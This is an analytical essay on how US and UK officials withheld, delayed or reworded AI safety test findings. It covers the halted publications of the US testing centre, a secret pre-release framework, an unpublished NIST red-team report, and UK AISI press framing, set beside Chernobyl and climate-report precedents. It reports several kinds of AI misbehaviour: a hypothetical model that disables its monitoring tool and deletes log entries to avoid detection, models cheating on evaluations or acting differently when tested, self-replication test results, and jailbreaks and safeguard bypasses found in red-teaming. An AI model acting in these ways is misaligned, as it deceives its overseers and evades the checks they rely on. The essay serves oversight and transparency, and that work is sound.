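The Soviet case involved a danger that reactor operators needed to know about. In the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, each control rod had a graphite section beneath the part that absorbs neutrons. When a fully raised rod started to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction there could briefly speed up. In some conditions, pressing the emergency shutdown button would therefore increase the power before reducing it.

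Engineers saw this effect in 1983 during tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. According to *INSAG-7* (1992), a report by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, the designers told other plants about it and promised changes. But they didn't make the necessary ones, and the operating instructions gave no proper warning. On 26 April 1986, Chernobyl's operators pressed the shutdown button with almost all the rods raised, and the reactor exploded within seconds. *INSAG-7* concluded that the shutdown may well have been the decisive factor.

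Before the Chernobyl accident, some people at the plants had received information about the reactor's flaws, the designers thought the dangerous conditions would never occur, and the operators had broken rules, so this wasn't a simple cover-up. Soviet officials reframed the evidence more deliberately afterwards. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, they put most of the blame on the operators, and the advisory group's first report largely accepted their account. *INSAG-7* corrected it six years later. Companies that run AI agents are now in a somewhat similar position to the operators, because they depend on others to tell them about flaws they can't easily discover.

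### The unpublished framework for testing frontier models

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. It told agencies to create a classified benchmarking process within 60 days to decide which AI systems count as "covered frontier models". It also called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing such a model, and selected "trusted partners" would also get early access to the model. The order did not classify this framework. According to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), the order stated that the framework was not a mandatory licensing requirement.

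The word "voluntary" soon became harder to believe. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide, and gave it 90 minutes to comply. Access to one of them, Mythos 5, was at first restored only to trusted partners whom the government didn't name. The reported order for the US testing centre to stop publishing came the same month.

On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was complete but wouldn't describe it. The official told reporters that calling something unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. The next day officials took invited companies through the finished text, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported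 that the public would not see it. The June order did not require publication.

Some of the contents leaked at once. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covered only closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, and didn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". In September, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the final version had no process for reporting AI incidents to the public. The second leak is more relevant to AI risk because a developer could follow the framework fully and the public might still hear nothing about an escaped agent.

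The White House gave few reasons at first. It didn't answer when a reporter asked for them, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), although officials had told companies that they planned a public event to promote the framework. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) mentioned two defences of the secrecy, national security and that the document was still evolving. One could argue more persuasively that thieves could use a list of trusted partners to learn which companies held a powerful hacking model before anyone else did.

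Critics came from across the political spectrum, and several accepted that some secrecy was necessary. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) wrote for the libertarian Cato Institute that officials should withhold anything that could help with a cyberattack. But Londoño saw no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one, because the purpose of testing is to give people grounds for trust. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. In *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, the AI Now Institute objected that only the participating companies would know the details. Semafor reported industry concerns that companies outside the briefings might not volunteer for a review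 they knew little about.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, sent FOIA requests to four agencies on 7 August. It sued on 1 September and asked the court to speed up the process. By then only the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, had responded substantively, saying that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) argued that the June order classified only the benchmarking. It also argued that a late answer would be useless, because new models were already going through the review and Congress might have to decide by 30 September whether to renew legal protections for companies that share cybersecurity information. A related government programme called GOLD EAGLE relied on those protections.

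In mid-September, the White House science office produced the first documents, 132 pages nearly all covered in grey boxes. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its requests, and the two sides reached an agreement about producing documents.

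The answer came on 30 October, and it was a complete refusal. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's letter and index, which list 60 pages:

- The framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July, withheld under exemptions 1, 3 and 5.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order from May, withheld under exemption 5. The government cited it as the record that covers the programmes' legal authority.
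- Twenty-eight emails and letters to AI developers about trusted partners, 46 pages in all, withheld under exemptions 1, 3 and 4. The government said that it had derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists.

Withholding the 28 messages is fairly easy to understand, because companies have an interest in keeping customer lists private. The case for withholding the framework is weaker. Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified information, and in August the White House official implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later. The Obama administration's order allows this even after a FOIA request, but only document by document and with a senior official's personal involvement or direction. Or parts of the framework may have been classified all along, in which case the company staff who saw those parts in August should have needed security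 clearances.

According to the letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security. That wording matches neither the standard for Secret information ("serious damage") nor the one for Top Secret ("exceptionally grave damage"), though the mismatch may just be loose drafting.

The government bases its Exemption 3 claim on a 2015 law that protects cybersecurity information shared with the government, and it isn't obvious how that covers rules the government wrote itself. Exemption 5 protects discussions before a decision, but courts have generally not let agencies use it to hide a policy they have adopted. The government also invoked the privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents and may be harder to defeat. Its broadest claim is that it could not reasonably separate and release any part of the seven pages, including any definitions it had already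 explained to companies.

The refusal shows officials withholding the rules of the tests from the public while sharing them with the companies under review. It doesn't show that anyone suppressed a finding about a dangerous model, because none of these records is a test result. The officials' motive remains uncertain. A judge could resolve much of the dispute by reading the seven pages in private, which no judge did in the Reynolds case. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's claims, and there is no sign of one since.

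## Who controls the US testing centre

Officials can keep a finding from the public without altering or classifying it, by deciding who runs the US testing centre, how much money it has or when its managers approve a report. The Freedom of Information Act lets outsiders demand a document that exists, but it gives them no say in these decisions.

### The report NIST never released

An early example comes from NIST, the centre's parent agency. In October 2024, NIST and the AI safety company Humane Intelligence ran a two-day red-teaming exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. About 40 AI researchers attacked Meta's Llama model, the AI platform Anote, Synthesia's avatar generator and a security system from Robust Intelligence to find their weaknesses. The researchers worked from NIST's guide to AI risks, which covers problems such as disinformation, leaks of private data and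 unhealthy emotional bonds between users and AI tools.

The researchers found 139 new ways to get past the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relays an investigation by Wired. Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when they asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. The researchers also found some categories in NIST's guide too vague to use.

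The participants wrote a report, and NIST didn't publish it. One participant confirmed this in *unofficial publication* (2025), a post on a Williams College website, where they dated it to January 2025 and invited readers to "draw your own conclusions".

The accounts of why NIST shelved the report come from unnamed people. Several told Wired that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. If so, the new administration did not have to give an order, because officials guessed what it would dislike. One participant suspected that the reason was hostility to work on diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory is that the government had become more interested in AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

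A former NIST staff member said that releasing similar studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too, and compared the situation to the past suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. So the change of president may have stopped a report that would have been hard to release anyway. The report may also have been held back because it criticised NIST's own guide and products whose makers had sent representatives to the exercise, though none of these people raised that possibility.

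None of them cited security either. NIST would have had a good reason to hold back the 139 working attacks, but it could still have published the types of failure and the criticism of its guide. The new administration didn't rule out publishing work from the whole programme, ARIA. In November, NIST (2025) published a report on an ARIA pilot evaluation that included red-teaming. The AI Action Plan had called for this kind of exercise in July, and had also called for NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" and "climate change" from its guidance. That fits the theory that the unpublished report's vocabulary caused more trouble than its findings, although the vocabulary would have been easy to change.

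### A director for four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the centre. Burns started on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday, according to unnamed people quoted in a Washington Post report, which Slashdot excerpted in *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). They said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which had been fighting with the administration for months. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk.

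The Commerce Department gave a milder account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), published in The Daily Signal, reports that a Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said that, while he was still going through onboarding, the department had decided to "move in a different direction". The department instead named Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

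It was fair to object that Burns would have been judging the models of Anthropic, a company he had only just left. But the department knew where he had worked when it chose him, and it could have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic. The reported objection instead concerned Anthropic's quarrel with the administration. If that was why he was removed, the next director had reason to consider how the White House would view a report before approving it, even though nobody has linked Burns's removal to a test result.

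### A deleted page and "more than 40" evaluations

The centre's May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI built on earlier partnerships, which NIST had renegotiated to match the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. Later that month the Commerce Department's page about the agreements disappeared. Its link first led to an error message and then to the centre's general website, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, which relays a Reuters report. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why.

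The page's removal is weak evidence of suppression. The companies' promises were already in the news, the text of NIST's announcement can still be read, and the testing continued. Some federal officials had publicly worried that government access to unreleased models would attract foreign spies, which would be a reason to publicize the arrangement less. The page also reflected well on the department. The Next Web expected readers to see the removal as a sign of disagreement inside the government, and the events of June make that interpretation more plausible.

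NIST also said in its announcement of the agreements that the centre had "completed" more than 40 evaluations, a figure that later accounts often misreport. By June, The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) had changed this to more than 40 published evaluations that served as a shared public baseline.

The public record is much smaller. NIST's lists of the centre's releases and the reports themselves show about five evaluations of named models by early May, made up of two evaluations of American models in 2024 and three reports on Chinese ones. Counting the three models in the first DeepSeek report separately brings the total to seven, which still leaves more than 30 completed evaluations unpublished. NIST hasn't explained what it counts as one evaluation, and some may have been brief retests of the same model. Others probably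 fell under confidentiality terms that developers had good reason to ask for. Still, the centre was withholding most of its results before anyone told it to stop publishing.

### The June instruction

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had directed the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who works in the White House. The pause was to last while the administration implemented the President's executive order of 2 June, and the centre would continue testing models and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story.

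The sources linked the instruction to growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. They also described a contest over who should review the most powerful models. The executive order was a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Some officials thought it gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied on the record that the President's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". In the remarks Gizmodo quotes, she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

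Three days after the Journal's story, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend two models. The centre seems to have tested the technology shortly beforehand, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concluded that these evaluations had little influence, and attributed the decision to a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. Without a published evaluation, outsiders couldn't judge whether the models' hacking abilities justified the suspension or should have prompted it sooner.

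The halt was not complete. Reports on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, came out in July, and NIST still lists the GLM-5.2 report among the centre's news. Either someone granted exceptions or the instruction never covered Chinese models. In both cases, the public kept getting the reports that suited American policy on China.

The reported reason for the pause was also temporary. The deadline for the classified benchmarking process passed at the start of August, around the time the White House finished its separate testing framework. Yet in November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. A temporary halt with no announced end date has much the same effect as a permanent one, though this doesn't prove that the reason was a pretext, because implementing an order can take longer than writing the rules.

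### What Congress and OpenAI asked for

Senator Budd, a Republican, made the first known objection from Congress. In a letter of 26 June, Budd argued that open findings help later researchers and the wider AI testing community. Budd accepted that the National Security Agency had expertise the centre lacked, and proposed that the two work together.

Budd's letter is also evidence of who was in charge. Budd addressed it to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and sent only a copy to the Commerce Secretary, whose department contains the centre. According to the letter, the new order gives the classified benchmarking to the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. The head of the NSA would decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

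In an August letter, the Democrat Khanna asked Lutnick to provide by 1 September the "specific justifications" for removing the centre's leaders, taking down information about the testing agreements and blocking the reports. The letter goes somewhat beyond the evidence by treating Fall's departure in July as another White House ouster. The Commerce Department told Axios that Fall had resigned, and an official there said the appointment had been temporary from the start. The department's April statement, as Mitchell quoted it, praised Fall's scientific leadership but didn't mention that the appointment was temporary. The omission is odd, but it isn't evidence that anyone forced him out.

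OpenAI called for a stronger centre the week before the halt became public, and ABC News reports that the company also asked policymakers to give the centre more money. OpenAI has its own interests in making this request, since a respected government test can reassure customers. But the request is evidence against the simplest version of the theory that the industry wanted the centre sidelined.

### A small budget and an acting head

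After Fall resigned, Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, had to run the centre as well. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks, but more than three months later it still hadn't. An acting head can approve a report just as a permanent one can, but someone who already runs a large agency has less time to read drafts and less reason to use their influence to defend a report.

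The budget has a similar effect. According to Transformer, the centre has about $15 million for 2026, which is $10 million plus half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund, while the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The difference shows in developers' own documents. Transformer found that OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of Mythos and Fable credited the British institute with discovering several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none.

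That comparison may understate the centre's work, because it does some of its testing in classified settings and might share its findings privately. But a tester with little money has to leave some questions uninvestigated. An administration that wanted fewer findings could keep the budget flat, and its motive would be almost impossible to prove, since most agencies ask for more money and don't get it.

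The funding record doesn't show a plan to deprive the centre of money. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), House members urged Congress to increase its funding, arguing that this would support the administration's own priorities. In July Kratsios told lawmakers that the centre would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). At the same hearing Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, said it probably needed close to $100 million a year. His bill to put the centre into law would authorise $20 million. A House committee approved the bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

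### What NIST went on publishing

In late July, while the centre had no permanent director, NIST opened a new platform for evaluating AI. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), developers volunteer their models and NIST runs them on sealed-off data, so that nobody can train a model on the answers. In August NIST released a draft guide to designing AI evaluations, open for public comment until 6 October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

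The platform and the draft guide both count against the idea that the administration wanted to end public work on AI testing. They are much weaker evidence about whether it would publish dangerous findings. A different division of NIST runs the platform, and its first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so a model's scores on them wouldn't show whether it could help a criminal break into a hospital's network. The draft guide explains how to test a model and doesn't report any test results. A government that wanted to look open while keeping awkward results private could release both, but so could a measurement agency doing its normal job.

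### The move toward the White House

On 12 October Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials, whom the report did not name, from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official, also unnamed, said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier. That would date the invitation to around April, the month Burns was removed and well before the instruction to stop publishing. If so, Cairncross was already one of the centre's managers in June, rather than an outsider overruling the Commerce Department.

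An unnamed White House official instead emphasised coordination problems with the Commerce Department, which the official said made it necessary to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. Each side gave an account that made it look good, with Commerce presenting Lutnick as generously sharing control and the White House official presenting the department as an obstacle. Neither account includes a reason for the public to see fewer results.

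In November, two anonymous sources told the Associated Press that the centre reports informally to the White House. An informal arrangement is harder for outsiders to check than a legal transfer. If a White House aide asks for a delay by phone, the organisation chart still shows NIST in charge, and a legislator who questions NIST's director may be questioning someone who didn't make the decision.

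Defenders of the arrangement told the Associated Press that closeness to the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, given how little its evaluations seem to have mattered in June. A tester whom the President's advisers know may find it easier to get a dangerous model fixed, but harder to publish a report that contradicts those advisers. The White House didn't answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre, and pointed instead to a new "Super Intelligence Force", named with the President's preferred term for AI, and to a report on risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

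### Which explanation fits best

Security is the reason with the most direct support, though that support comes from unnamed sources in one newspaper. It fits the timing, because Anthropic released a public version of Mythos the same week that the halt became known, after holding the model back over its hacking ability. It fits the exceptions less well. The joint report on Kimi K3 gave hacking results for a model that anyone would soon be able to download, and included a warning that the model's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting offensive operations. The American models may have been withheld from similar reporting because they were much better hackers, so an attacker would gain more from knowing their scores. That could justify withholding the scores, but not whether a model's safeguards held after a developer had fixed them.

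Rivalry between agencies explains more of what happened, including why officials built a new testing process alongside an existing one and why White House staff wanted the centre's leaders near them. An agency that alone holds the test results has an advantage in every argument about what to do with a model, and it loses some of that advantage once the results are public. Officials can sincerely believe the security argument and also notice that it gives them control.

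Better coordination is a reasonable aim, and Transformer's account of the June decisions suggests that the government needed more of it. That aim could justify the new reporting lines but not the halt, because agencies can coordinate first and publish afterwards.

Nobody has yet produced a draft, message or witness showing that officials softened the centre's findings to please the technology industry, as critics fear. The administration's treatment of Anthropic is also hard to reconcile with a wish to protect developers in general. A more plausible motive is protecting the government's own policy, since a public evaluation could have embarrassed whoever decided to suspend or restore Anthropic's models. That is still an inference from who stood to gain. The halt may have had little to do with AI. In August, Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*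 (2026) reported a similar cut in public reporting by the military's own weapons testers.

The best-supported explanation for the June instruction is a mixture of security concerns and rivalry between agencies. Burns's removal looks more like a result of political hostility to Anthropic. There is too little evidence to explain why the web page was deleted.

None of these cases is known to involve a finding of misalignment. The 139 attacks in Arlington exposed weak safeguards, which people exploited on purpose. Reports of the June instruction describe concern about what models could help people do, and do not mention models pursuing aims of their own. The centre's closest thing to a misalignment finding is its December 2025 account of models cheating on evaluations, which NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* continued to feature. The 30 or so unpublished evaluations may contain something worse. But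 NIST did not include misalignment among the focus areas it presented for the centre in March, so the testers may also have hardly looked for it.

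## Rewording findings and choosing which risks to stress

Officials who publish a test result still choose how to word it. Rewording it can serve their interests nearly as well as withholding it, and is harder to criticise because every sentence in the published version may be true.

### Five ways to reword one result

Suppose testers gave the model that deletes its log entries the same programming job 200 times. The model got the programming right in 190 runs. In 24 runs, or 12%, it switched off the monitoring tool, and in 18 of those it also deleted the log entries that recorded this. It never tried to leave the simulated network. The previous version had switched off the tool in 4% of runs, and a competitor's model did so in 15%. After reading the model's written reasoning, the testers thought it had probably deleted the entries to avoid detection, but they couldn't rule out that it was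 clearing disk space.

An official who dislikes a test result can report the answer to a narrower question. For example, the official could truthfully say that the model made no attempt to escape its test environment, and readers who worry about losing control of AI may take that as a full answer. This is hard to spot because a reader has to know what else the testers looked for.

The same 12% can look better or worse depending on what it is compared with. It is slightly better than the competitor's 15% but three times the predecessor's 4%. A buyer choosing between two products may need the first comparison, while a legislator who wants to know whether models are getting harder to supervise needs the second. Ratios can also make a small gap sound large, as some of the US centre's figures on DeepSeek did.

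Officials can reword a finding by adding or removing statements of uncertainty. "It is unclear whether the deletions were deliberate, and the network was artificial" is accurate but leaves out what the testers thought most likely. Removing the doubt gives "the model covers its tracks", which overstates the finding. British ministers left out a caveat in this way when they repeated the scientists' reassurance about BSE. It helps to check whether the same doubts apply to the other results, since the network was just as artificial in the 190 runs where the model programmed correctly.

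Leading with the favourable result works because many readers stop reading early. The official could write that the model "completed 95% of its assignments correctly" and mention the interrupted monitoring four paragraphs later.

Renaming a problem can change who deals with it. If the report is about "log retention" instead of concealment, it goes to the engineers who maintain the logs. They may make the entries impossible to delete, which is useful, but nobody will ask why the model deleted any.

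An agency that gains from alarm can use the same methods. It could write "New model sabotages its supervisors three times as often", choosing the worst comparison, leaving out the testers' doubt and using "sabotages" to describe switching off a tool. Publishing the full counts protects readers against most of this because they can make their own comparisons. But if officials narrowed the question before the test, the counts won't include the results that a broader test would have produced.

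### Philip Cooney's edits to climate reports

The best-documented case of a government rewording scientific findings comes from climate science. The evidence includes drafts with an official's handwriting on them, a witness from inside the government and testimony to Congress, all of which AI cases lack.

Philip Cooney became chief of staff of the White House Council on Environmental Quality in 2001. He was a lawyer without scientific training who had worked on climate policy for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association. In 2002 and 2003 he edited climate reports that government scientists and their supervisors had already approved. Rick Piltz, who worked in the office coordinating federal climate research, resigned in March 2005 and gave documents to The New York Times, which published examples that June:

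- Scientists had written that many observations indicate the Earth "is undergoing" relatively rapid change. Cooney made it "may be undergoing".
- In a sentence about how difficult it is to attribute ecological changes to the climate, he inserted "extremely" before "difficult".
- He added "significant and fundamental" before the word "uncertainties".
- He crossed out a paragraph on how warming would reduce mountain glaciers and snowpack, and complained in the margin of "speculative findings/musings".

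In 2003, White House officials also edited the climate section of a general report that the Environmental Protection Agency was preparing on the state of the environment. The draft cited a study showing that recent temperatures had risen sharply compared with the past 1,000 years. The officials replaced that study with one, partly funded by the American Petroleum Institute, that disputed it. The agency's staff warned in a memo that the section no longer reflected the scientific consensus, and the agency then dropped the section from the report.

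The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform examined more than 27,000 pages of documents. In *Political Interference with Climate Change Science Under the Bush Administration* (2007), its Democratic majority counted at least 294 edits by Cooney and his colleagues to the government's strategic plan for climate research. Of these, 181 exaggerated or emphasised scientific uncertainty, and 113 played down the human role in warming.

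The administration replied that the edits were part of a normal review in which many agencies comment on a draft. Scientists could reject Cooney's suggestions, and the National Academy of Sciences later endorsed the finished plan. Cooney told the committee in 2007 that he had relied on the Academy's own 2001 report on climate change, which discussed large uncertainties. He also testified that his loyalty was to the President and the administration's policies.

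Parts of this defence are reasonable. Reviewers outside a scientific team can catch overstatement, and the committee counted only edits in one direction, so its total can't show whether other edits made the text stronger. But the Academy, which Cooney himself cited, had also concluded in 2001 that recent warming was probably due mostly to human activities, and White House officials deleted that conclusion from the environment report.

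One inserted "may" looks like ordinary caution, so the pattern of edits became visible only when someone compared whole drafts. Cooney resigned two days after the newspaper story and soon took a job at ExxonMobil.

### Taking "safety" out of the name

Nobody has published a comparable set of marked-up drafts for a government report on AI, but governments renamed their AI testing bodies publicly. Britain's technology secretary announced the first renaming, from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute, at a security conference in Munich on 14 February 2025.

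In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name reflected risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle left to other programmes in the department. It gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office and was instructed to test models "wherever they come from". Kyle also wrote that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, so misalignment remained within the institute's remit.

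UK AISI stopped focusing on bias when it put "security" in its name, but it kept researching what models might do by themselves. Ten months after the renaming, it published results on models' ability to evade human control, along with some on persuasion and emotional dependence, which few people would call security issues. In May 2026 it released a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee.

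Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the change for a different reason. She saw it as a turn towards defence and national security, and warned that superficial checks done in the name of security could clear AI systems for military use before they were ready. She wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry. The government's institute has since added a partnership with Microsoft to test dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

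The American changes went further and began before the centre was renamed. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent a revised agreement to the outside researchers working with the US testing centre. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and it asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It had also dropped a request for tools to label AI-generated content and trace its origin.

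When the Commerce Secretary renamed the centre that June, he complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The administration seems to have objected mainly to work on discrimination and misinformation. But "AI safety" was also the usual name for research on models that deceive people or resist control, so removing the phrase affected that research too, whether or not anyone intended it.

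The centre's new focus on "demonstrable risks" also makes misalignment harder to include. A model's ability to help with a cyber-attack is fairly easy to demonstrate, but hidden behaviour may take months of searching to demonstrate. In a December 2025 post, the centre described models cheating on evaluations, but treated this largely as a threat to accurate measurement. That view is natural for a measurement agency, and the results were useful to other testers, but a legislator reading the post might not realise that it also concerned models acting against their makers' intentions.

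Organisations usually choose a name after deciding their priorities, so the new name doesn't explain everything the centre stopped doing. A name has more effect on outsiders, such as researchers deciding whether to apply for a job there and legislators deciding what to ask about.

### A 40-fold improvement that every system failed

When full findings are public, anyone can compare them with the press release to look for reframing. The UK's AI Security Institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report on 18 December 2025, based on two years of testing more than 30 models. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explained that it had until then shared results mainly within government and with AI companies.

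The best news was that safeguards had become harder to break. Expert testers tried to get two systems, released six months apart, to answer requests about biological misuse. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. Breaking the first system took 10 minutes and relied on a weakness that was already public. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new technique. The testers found a universal jailbreak for both, as they had for every other system they had tested.

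The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* clearly qualified this result. Developers guard against biological misuse better than most other kinds. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and the institute had seen much less progress on open-weight models. More capable models did not reliably have stronger safeguards. The institute wrote that progress could seem "rapid or very muted" depending on which systems and types of misuse one measured.

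The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* listed improved safeguards as its first finding, although the institute's own report had begun with the rapid growth in capabilities. The government disclosed that every system remained vulnerable and that protection varied between companies, but it ended the same sentence with "huge strides are being made". It then reported a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between "model generations", without mentioning that the figure came from two systems and one kind of misuse.

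Other findings also changed on the way from the institute's report to the press release.

| Subject | What the institute reported | What the press release told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking safeguards | 10 minutes for one system and over 7 hours for another, on biological misuse | Minutes to several hours "between model generations" |
| Evading human control | Success on simplified self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% in two years; no sign yet of models attempting this unprompted | Early signs of autonomy, only in controlled experiments; no "harmful or spontaneous behaviour" |
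| Help for novices | Non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virus experiment | Models help non-experts do lab work once out of their reach |

The gap between the finding and its rewording is widest in the row on human control. The institute had looked for two specific behaviours: models copying themselves without instruction and models deliberately doing badly on tests. It searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for deliberate poor performance and found no cases, but warned that its monitors might miss some. It also noted that a few models had recognised a test and acted differently. The phrase "No harmful or spontaneous behaviour" covers far more than the institute had looked for and omits its doubt about the monitors.

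Two news outlets made the safeguards result sound even broader. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* changed "between model generations" to "across multiple model generations", although it did mention that every system was vulnerable. The UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* put both halves of the result in the headline but repeated the 40-fold figure without limiting it to biology. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) led with the bad news. The press release therefore didn't determine the coverage, but reporters who relied on it couldn't tell how narrow the comparison was.

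This is a mild case of reframing. The government released the full report on the same day, included some worrying capability figures, and warned that the tests didn't assess real-world risk. UK AISI used a similar gloss a week later, when its list of the year's achievements summed up the trends as rapid capability growth "alongside improving safeguards". A press officer's choice of the largest favourable number can be explained without a conspiracy. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) openly lists highlighting the institute's "world‑leading technical work" as one aim of publication, and a result that shows safeguards improving with the institute's help serves that aim well.

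### The institute's letter to the Prime Minister

Less than a year later, a different Prime Minister used the institute's work to raise the alarm. The institute's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham on Sunday 29 November 2026. They wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They believed capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but said this was also "highly uncertain".

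Other parts of the letter were firmer. The directors found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Woollacott's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026) reported that they also had measurements showing that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, that by February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and that the strongest models since then were improving faster still.

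Burnham spoke the next day to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of House of Commons committee chairs. The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows him reading out both passages that contain "highly uncertain". Between them, he added in his own words that recursive self-improvement appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months". Within hours, the Reuters story had attributed those words to the letter, apparently by accident, and so presented a politician's comment as a scientific finding.

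Burnham's office was less careful than he was. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which went online ten minutes before the letter, didn't include the phrase "highly uncertain". It quoted Burnham as saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point", and described AI as advancing "much faster than anyone expected". It was more cautious elsewhere, with phrases such as "it looks like we could be". It also discussed a recent cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham thought the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it, although investigations were still under way. The attack is a reason to take AI misuse seriously, but it is weak evidence about whether AI will escape human control, and readers could easily confuse the two risks.

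Removing doubt made the danger sound more certain here, while Cooney's adding doubt had the opposite effect. More importantly, Cooney changed the scientists' own text, and the public saw only the edited version until Piltz came forward. Burnham read the caveats aloud and had the original published the same afternoon, so anyone could check how he used it.

The letter also suited Burnham's existing policy. Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, reported that Burnham told the United Nations in September that he would make AI central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, and seek a single set of global standards. At the committee he set out four principles for those talks: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. His office named the intended agreement the "Manchester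 Compact" and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The institute also benefited, because it would draft proposed standards for the G20 and offer its expertise to other countries.

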